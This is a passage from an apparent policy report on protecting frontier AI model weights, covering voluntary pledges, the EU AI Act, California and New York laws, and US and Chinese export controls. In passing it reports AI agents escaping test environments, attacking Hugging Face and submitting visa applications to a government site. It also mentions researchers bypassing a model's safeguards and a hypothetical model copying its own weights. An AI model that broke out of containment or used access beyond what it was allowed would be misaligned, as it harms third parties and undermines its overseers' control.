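Silence lowers the estimate only from 70% to 58%. Nobody knows what share of companies with a programme would mention it, but if 90% would, the same calculation gives 19%, and silence becomes fairly strong evidence of a gap.

Wang and colleagues argue that the score could be higher. At least one company met every indicator, so companies can evidently say something about each without compromising their security. This is persuasive for basic facts, such as the existence of an insider-threat programme, which any competent thief would assume. It is less persuasive for the facts an outsider would need to judge whether the programme works, such as what it monitors and how many people can copy the weights.

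The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers took companies' statements as given and could not test them. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on weights, yet the security reviews reported in 2026 put both at or below SL3. Even a company that describes its controls truthfully can lose its weights to a capable attacker.

Other early reviews used different methods and had the same difficulty. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing models for dangerous behaviour and on watermarking, but less on sharing information. The companies' answers were short, so they were no easier to verify than published documents. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same year, the independent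 researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly. His example was the promise to reward people who report flaws, which was worded so loosely that a scheme excluding many model faults would arguably comply.

The promise on weights is similarly vague. It requires an "appropriately secure environment", which might mean a locked server room or a completely isolated network. The requirement to limit access to people who need it for their jobs is more precise, because an inspector could compare a list of those with access against their duties.

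Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges state what evidence would show they have been fulfilled, apply only to companies in the relevant line of business, and allow the public to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing. Public verification is the hardest of these to apply to weights, for the reasons the researchers give. A company could show an auditor what it cannot safely publish, and the auditor could publish a verdict without the details. The 2023 commitments included no such arrangement.

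### Promises that each company writes for itself

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven included companies from outside the United States, such as Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

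The signatories promised to manage risk better, be more accountable and provide enough transparency for outsiders. According to Transformer, this meant committing to write policies on how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act. METR counts at least twelve developers that now have such a policy. It is harder to establish whether they follow it, because each company chose its own standard.

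Signatories to the White House text at least all faced the same three questions about weights. The companies' own frameworks are hard to compare because Anthropic names the attackers it means to withstand and OpenAI does not. Scoring frameworks on whether they mention weights would give a demanding promise the same mark as an easy one.

A company that writes its own framework can also change what counts as a breach without anyone's agreement, whereas a government that finds a treaty inconvenient has to persuade the other parties to amend it or else break it openly. The company may have good reasons for a change, such as better knowledge of which controls work, and a fixed list of security measures would go out of date quickly. But a company that lowers its standard before falling short of it has not broken its promise, so a perfect compliance record would prove little unless someone also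 tracked the revisions.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The American government returned to voluntary pledges in 2026. In June, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because they endangered computer security. As calls for regulation grew, he chose what he called corporate "self-policing". On 29 September he and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI).

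The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the terms at length. Each company agrees to

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
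- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of these four terms mentions model weights. The controls concern what a model might do to other people's systems, not the theft of weights from the company's own. The terms might cover a model that escaped its environment and copied its weights elsewhere, since that would involve unintended access to a technical system, but they would not obviously cover an employee who copied the weights onto a disk.

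| | White House commitments (2023) | White House Accord (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Terms on weights | Secure storage, insider-threat detection, limited access | None among the four terms |
| Outside check | None for weights | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments still stand, because nobody withdrew them when the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Five of the six companies in the Accord, all except xAI, had signed them. No auditor checks what these five promised about weights in 2023, and the Accord, which promises auditors, doesn't mention weights. Microsoft and Amazon, which earned three of the eight points on weights, did not sign the Accord.

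The companies could close that gap themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they are free to ask their auditors to inspect how weights are stored. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as reported in Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore examine different things and both report that the controls work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason not to displease the company.

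Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". In Becker's terms, the auditor raises the chance that somebody notices a failure, but the expected penalty remains zero because there is no penalty for failing. A critical report might still put pressure on a board, and legislation remains possible. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

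### What has followed the Accord

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. After its first meeting, Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force also asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk. One of them, "model control and accountability", sounds broad enough to include the theft of weights, though the reports of the meeting do not mention theft.

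Clayton has taken a firmer tone than the Accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says that developers are responsible when their products hack into government or private websites. His example was incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted to the State Department during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent it from happening again. Officials can evidently put pressure on a company without a specific law, at least when the failure reaches their own systems, but a quiet theft of weights would not alert them in this way.

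The most important proposal for protecting weights may therefore be a reporting duty. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's reported charter raises the question of whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. Such a duty would help with attribution, because intelligence agencies can investigate a theft that a company has noticed but cannot trace. It would help less with detection and, like a fine for losing weights, might discourage companies from looking for thefts. The same article quotes objections from Democrats in Congress. Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections.

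CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, from a White House statement, that officials met the signatories on 3 December and the two sides set dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

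These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. A scorecard could record whether a company has hired an auditor, with no need to interpret vague language. But the companies' own boards will do the first review of compliance, perhaps only a month after the auditors start work. If the task force's 120 days run from 4 October, its report to the president is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for those reviews, so the task force may have few independent findings to use.

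## Security duties backed by law

American power companies, defence contractors and hospitals must by law protect certain things from thieves and saboteurs. Some of these duties began as voluntary standards, so their history gives an idea of what happens when a promise becomes law. Europe and California have recently passed laws that cover the security of model weights, though neither has yet applied them to a theft.

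### What eight older systems have in common

A table in the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues lists eight American systems of security rules, though the text refers to seven. The eight cover chemical plants, electricity, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence contractors' data, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of them worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

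Mitch and colleagues tie compliance to four elements: an overseer with legal authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; verification that companies meet them; and consequences for companies that don't. When one element was weak, companies complied less or the checks missed serious gaps.

| System | What was weak | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, before 2005 | Legal authority | Some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards |
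| Health records | Staff | The number of investigators fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while complaints and incidents rose |
| Cloud services | Capacity to process applications | Some federal agencies used uncertified services |
| Payment cards | Scanning tools | Some companies got certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses |
| Chemical plants | Up-to-date requirements | Officials left the guidance on cybersecurity unrevised for more than a decade |

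A legal duty can also lapse. The chemical programme's authority expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce its rules.

This evidence is only suggestive, because every system had all four elements to some extent, leaving no case without one for comparison. Compliance also doesn't guarantee security, since a company can meet every requirement and still lose its data. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on how well the regulated companies withstand attacks to say firmly which approach gives the best security.

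They nevertheless rate four options for AI developers on security and likely compliance. Mandatory government standards rate highest on both, but impose the heaviest burden on industry. Security conditions for developers that sell to federal agencies rate medium on both, industry-run certification medium-low, and voluntary cooperation low. The ratings seem sensible, but they rest on judgement because of the missing data.

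The study is more useful on how to write the requirements. A prescriptive rule specifies a measure, such as a ban on keeping weights on laptops. Compliance is easy to check, but companies may do only what the rule requires and neglect everything else. An outcome-based rule specifies a result, such as keeping out a criminal gang, and lets the company choose the means. An official then has to review each company's plan, which is hard for the more than one million organisations under the health rules. It should be much easier for the dozen or so frontier developers with published safety policies.

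### Electricity: voluntary standards become law

In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of the industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC had no legal power to make them. NERC itself asked for legislation. After further blackouts, including the grid's largest, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the standards mandatory.

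The industry still drafts the standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Some cover protecting the grid from cyber and physical attack. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but in practice fines have been much lower. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards, or about $79,000 per violation. It did not name the utility, for security reasons, so the penalty caused less of the public embarrassment that other regulators use to encourage compliance.

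It's hard to say whether 127 violations mean the law was failing or working. Nobody audited compliance as forcefully before 2005, and inspectors who start looking will find more violations. A company with no recorded violations may be secure, or it may not have been inspected thoroughly. Any count of violations by AI developers would have the same problem.

The mandatory standards also have gaps. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The review found that the industry-written rules did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards body recommends. Letting companies write their own rules risks such gaps, although companies also know their systems better than officials do.

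Two features of electricity helped make the rules mandatory. The first is that everyone notices a blackout, whereas a theft of model weights might leave no public evidence. The second is that a careless utility can cut off its neighbours' power, which gives careful utilities a reason to want binding rules for everyone. Careful AI developers have a weaker version of that reason, since a rival that steals one developer's model can undercut the others too. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* suggests that at least one large developer is willing to discuss national rules.

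### Defence contractors: the end of taking their word for it

American defence contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. The Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS) includes a standard contract clause, 252.204-7012, that requires them to protect this information. For years the department let contractors attest to their own compliance.

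Mitch and colleagues report that the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor login, which RAND's scale for model weights includes even at its lowest level. In October 2024 the department completed rules that require many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

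A company's assessment of its own security can differ widely from an outsider's. The US Justice Department announced in March 2025 that the contractor MORSECORP had reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. MORSECORP corrected its report almost a year after that, when the government had already served it with a subpoena. It agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

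The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, so it did not need to prove that anyone had stolen anything. A similar approach could work for model weights, because a developer's records and systems would show whether it had lied about its security controls.

MORSECORP may be an extreme example, but self-assessment also made compliance look better than it was in health care. The US health department relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of its rules on patient records. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that noncompliance was widespread and that many lacked basic safeguards. These cases are a reason to be cautious about AI developers' own statements that they protect their weights well.

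The Defense Department can easily penalise a contractor by refusing to give it more work. That threat would be weaker against an AI developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere and could stop selling to the government. Mitch and colleagues make the same point about companies that handle classified information, which may leave if the requirements cost more than the contracts are worth. They also report that many small firms find the defence rules a serious barrier to entry. This is less of a problem for frontier developers, which can presumably afford security staff.

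### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act directly requires some providers to guard their models' weights. Under Article 55(1)(d), providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not define "adequate", so on its own the duty is about as vague as the White House commitments of 2023.

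The voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company must

- state which attackers its security should withstand, including outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own insiders;
- put measures in place to meet that goal, including protection for unreleased weights wherever it stores or uses them;
- maintain the protection until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them;
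- report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of its systems, within five days of learning of it.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This fits deterrence theory quite well, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The developer has to judge which model is more capable, and the answer could differ between tasks such as writing software and designing a virus.

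OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI also signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is a way to show compliance with the Act, but companies that do not sign still have the legal duty. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these companies have to meet the code's three chapters in another way.

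These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

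That is probably enough to change a large developer's calculations. In the earlier invented example, deterring the negligent developer took the threat of a fine of about $65 million, and the maximum fine for a company with $2.2 billion in turnover is higher than that. But the example assumed that a fine was likely, and the Commission has no record we can use to estimate the likelihood. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

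The same article describes a channel for engineers, contractors and other insiders to report violations anonymously. This may be especially useful for weights, because an employee knows whether 20 people or 2,000 can copy them and an outsider usually doesn't. The general complaints form, by contrast, doesn't cover the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

### What the Commission has done so far

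The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday.)

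These requests are the closest the Commission has come so far to examining the security of weights. According to Mondaq, in one set the Commission asked how developers safeguard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, which could easily include theft. It also asked about outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The public has not seen the answers, but they should be more reliable than statements in a blog post because companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

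The Commission then turned to AI agents that had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. The threat matters to a company that sells access to its models in Europe, but carrying it out would do nothing about a stolen copy.

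The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Inspectors would learn little about how securely a developer stores the weights by testing a model's behaviour. They would have to examine servers, access lists and logs. If the tests require a copy of the weights, the Commission will have to guard that copy.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the agent incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said the companies themselves did not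 always know what their agents were doing.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. It had imposed no penalty by then, and an investigation would concern the agents and not the theft of weights. An investigation could also anger the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of using its rules against American companies. Pressure from the administration might make the Commission slower to fine the two companies, and so make punishment less likely.

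Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models also matters for theft, because the most valuable weights often belong to a model that its developer has not yet released. If it does not, someone could steal such a model without its developer having broken European law, however poor the developer's security. The code of practice does cover unreleased weights, but a signatory could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the law behind it. The Commission would probably reply that Article 55 refers to risks from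 developing models as well as from selling them, which suggests that the duty starts before release.

### What American states require

The United States has no comparable federal law. OpenAI's blueprint describes three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) as a start on harmonised rules.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, but the law does not set a minimum level of security. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

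In effect, California makes companies' own promises enforceable. A company can still avoid a violation by weakening its framework first, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so the public can see that it has lowered its standard.

The reporting duty in SB 53 is narrower than the European one. Stealing weights or accessing them without authorisation counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copies a frontier model and uses it to write software would not trigger a report. The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the invented example, good security cost the developer an extra $47 million, while a 72% chance of a single $1 million fine costs it $720,000 on average. Repeated violations could lead to a larger total, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity.

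New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and said developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### California's case against OpenAI

No regulator in Europe or California is publicly known to have penalised a developer for failing to protect its weights. The closest case is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state had begun a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

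The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

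Part of the complaint is relevant to weight theft, although none of this concerns stolen weights. It alleges that for several weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Hundreds of agents were involved. A company that overlooks that much unauthorised activity might also overlook a terabyte of weights being copied out slowly, though its weight storage may be monitored much better than the test environment was.

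The case also shows that a state can act without a specialised AI law. General laws against deceiving customers already cover a developer that exaggerates its security, much as the False Claims Act covered MORSECORP. These laws are less effective against a developer that says nothing about its security, and many signatories to the 2023 commitments published nothing specific about their weights.

### Whether developers behave differently

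It is too early to tell whether these laws have made weights more secure. European enforcement began about four months ago, SB 53 is less than a year old, and the defence rules took five years to get from a critical audit to a final rule on outside assessment. In early 2025, before enforcement began, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026).

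The limited evidence on security itself is discouraging. In August, about a year after the European duty began to apply, Anthropic conceded that its protections were insufficient. The security reviews reported in 2026 rated neither Anthropic nor OpenAI above SL3. The companies may have improved a good deal since 2025 and still be at that level, but nobody has published comparable ratings from before and after the law that would show whether they did.

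The law has changed what companies disclose, at least to officials. They have reported incidents to the AI Office and answered its questions, which the White House commitments did not require. But a developer cannot report a theft it has not noticed, and neither the AI Office nor California has announced a programme to inspect how developers store their weights.

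## The record of export rules on model weights

Export rules can cover model weights even where no law sets a standard for how well developers must guard them, and violating those rules can be a crime. The United States tried to apply such rules to frontier models in January 2025 and again in June 2026, but gave up within months each time. China proposed its own controls on weights in October 2026.

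### How someone exports a file

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces for goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Under them, sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, whether by emailing a file to Toronto or flying there with a disk. Releasing technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas but not permanent residents or refugees. A company in San Francisco can therefore export controlled technology by letting an engineer on a work visa open a file in its office.

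Sending a file abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But to run a model on a foreign server, the company has to decrypt the weights there, and the exception no longer applies.

China's Export Control Law has a similar two-part definition of export. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), the law covers both moving controlled items out of China and supplying them from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. The catalogue that China proposes to use for weights belongs to a separate system, where the main test is whether the technology moves out of China.

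Customs officers play no part in enforcing these rules, because they compare goods with declarations at ports and airports, and weights sent over a network pass through neither. Governments rely on the holder to work out whether a file is on the control list, apply for a licence and keep records. This is enough for companies that mean to comply, but a company that secretly sends weights abroad won't apply for a licence. The government may find such a transfer harder to detect than a theft, because only the company that made it could report it.

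### Control 4E091

The Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a control, under the code 4E091, on the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them.

A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Anyone storing the weights abroad would have had to meet security conditions, but these did not cover copies kept in the United States. A developer that kept all its weights there could therefore have protected them poorly without breaking the rule.

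Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the control rescinded, while Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq (2026), refer to a policy of non-enforcement. The difference has little effect on developers today, but a later administration could revive an unenforced rule faster than it could write a new one. No developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so nobody knows how well companies would have complied.

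### Eighteen days in June

The department's second attempt concerned two named models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for checking models before release. Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use.

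Within days an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. According to Mondaq's account of public reporting, the workaround gave users the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic the is-informed letter, which required a licence for all foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

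A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality. It would need this information to comply with any future letter of this kind without shutting off access for everyone.

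The department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk. They doubt much of the rest:

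- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The letter treated remote use of a model as a controlled release.
- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.
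- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter named no such item.
- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter applied to foreign people from everywhere.

The first two objections seem the strongest, since companies had relied on the advisory opinions for years. They also limit how much the episode shows about weights. If a developer sends a file of weights to a customer in another country, the question of whether remote use is an export doesn't arise. The department would still have to show that the weights are an item it controls, and 4E091 was written to settle that question.

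Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter after losing access to Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls gave Legion most of what it wanted from a court, which makes a ruling on the main question less likely.

Anthropic complied quickly and went further than the letter required. The company was in the United States, the government could name it, and any official with an account could check whether the models still worked. In Becker's terms, the chance of detecting a breach was close to one. None of these conditions would hold for a secret transfer of weights.

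The letter may even have made copying more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise such countries to hedge, partly by using open-weight models. Buying access is usually the best legal alternative to stealing weights, but if a supplier can withdraw it in 90 minutes, a less scrupulous government might place more value on a stolen copy that nobody can switch off.

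### China's draft controls

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a national catalogue of export controls. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The ministries proposed to prohibit the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

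Weights fall mainly on the restricted side. An exporter would need a licence for the weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of a large model that reaches a threshold:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters, which here means weights;
- a place in the global top 10 in certain public evaluations at the time of export.

Press accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restrictions cover models trained on "important data" that also have either two trillion parameters or a top-10 ranking. "Important data" is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. By that account, the restrictions would not cover a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages.

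The newspaper seems to have merged two entries. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, whose analysis lists the announcement and its annex among its legal sources, treats the three thresholds as alternatives, so meeting any one is enough. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) and ChinaTalk say the same. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats models trained on important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions. One applies where such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer meets further conditions. A model that qualifies for one of these exceptions can still fall under the entry on large models.

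The choice of test makes a large difference because the three tests cover very different sets of models. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10²⁶ operations in training, and the highest figure was about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many use designs in which only a small part of the model works on any one task, so their models have many parameters for the amount of computing used to train them. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just under two trillion parameters.

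The ranking test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, special skills, number of uses, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't specify who does the ranking. A model ranked ninth on one narrow list might need a licence, and could stop needing one a month later if newer models pushed it to eleventh.

### What China leaves free

The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it appeared, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the answers. Under the ministry's test, restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside. Foreign customers may therefore use a restricted model over the internet without a licence, and companies may put a lightweight version on customers' devices. Installing the full model on a server abroad counts as an export, even if the Chinese developer owns the server and does not share the model.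 In that case, the developer could get an automatic licence.

The AI controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic publication, so anyone may continue to copy Kimi K3. A first release is harder because the weights are not yet public. The ministry offers an automatic licence for first releases and promises that exports can generally go ahead as soon as the developer reports them, but it has not yet settled who qualifies or how to apply. National Law Review adds that this licence is not available for prohibited technology, such as models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

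ChinaTalk notes that the new rules create an odd incentive, because a developer with a model above the thresholds can avoid them by publishing its weights before the rules take effect. A control on exporting weights would then have led to their release worldwide.

### The registration already in force

The licence requirements are only proposals, but the announcement also created a registration duty that took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register first on a ministry website, including for exports already under way. The duty applies when an exporter transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must give details of both parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price, as etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術*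 (2026) reports.

Companies have to register, but this does not mean they have to ask permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed this duty, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases. The American law firm Akin says in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the range of activities companies must register remains unsettled. A developer that publishes weights this winter may be unsure whether to fill in the form.

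Registration lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries asked for comments on the previous revision on 2 January 2025 and published the final text on 15 July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would become final in late April 2027. The ministries could move faster, but they have more to define this time, including the terms of the automatic licences.

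China can already stop a transfer by other means. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that made AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal, and the parties then had to reverse it. ChinaTalk says a similar sale would need an export licence under the new rules. Reversing a sale works less well for files than for a factory, because the buyer may keep a copy of the files.

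| | Control 4E091 (US, 2025) | Letter to Anthropic (US, 2026) | Announcement No. 48 (China, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What needs a licence | Unpublished weights of models above 10²⁶ operations | Any transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to a foreign person | Weights and other core technology of models that pass any one of three tests |
| Use over the internet | Free | Needs a licence | Free |
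| Published weights | Free | Neither model's weights were public | Free once public; automatic licence proposed for a first release |
| Time in force | Main duties never applied | 18 days | Registration since 16 October; licensing proposed |

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Neither government restricts the export of published weights, and the United States learned why in an earlier dispute over encryption. Until the end of 1996, the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, so Americans needed the kind of licence that applied to weapons to export it.

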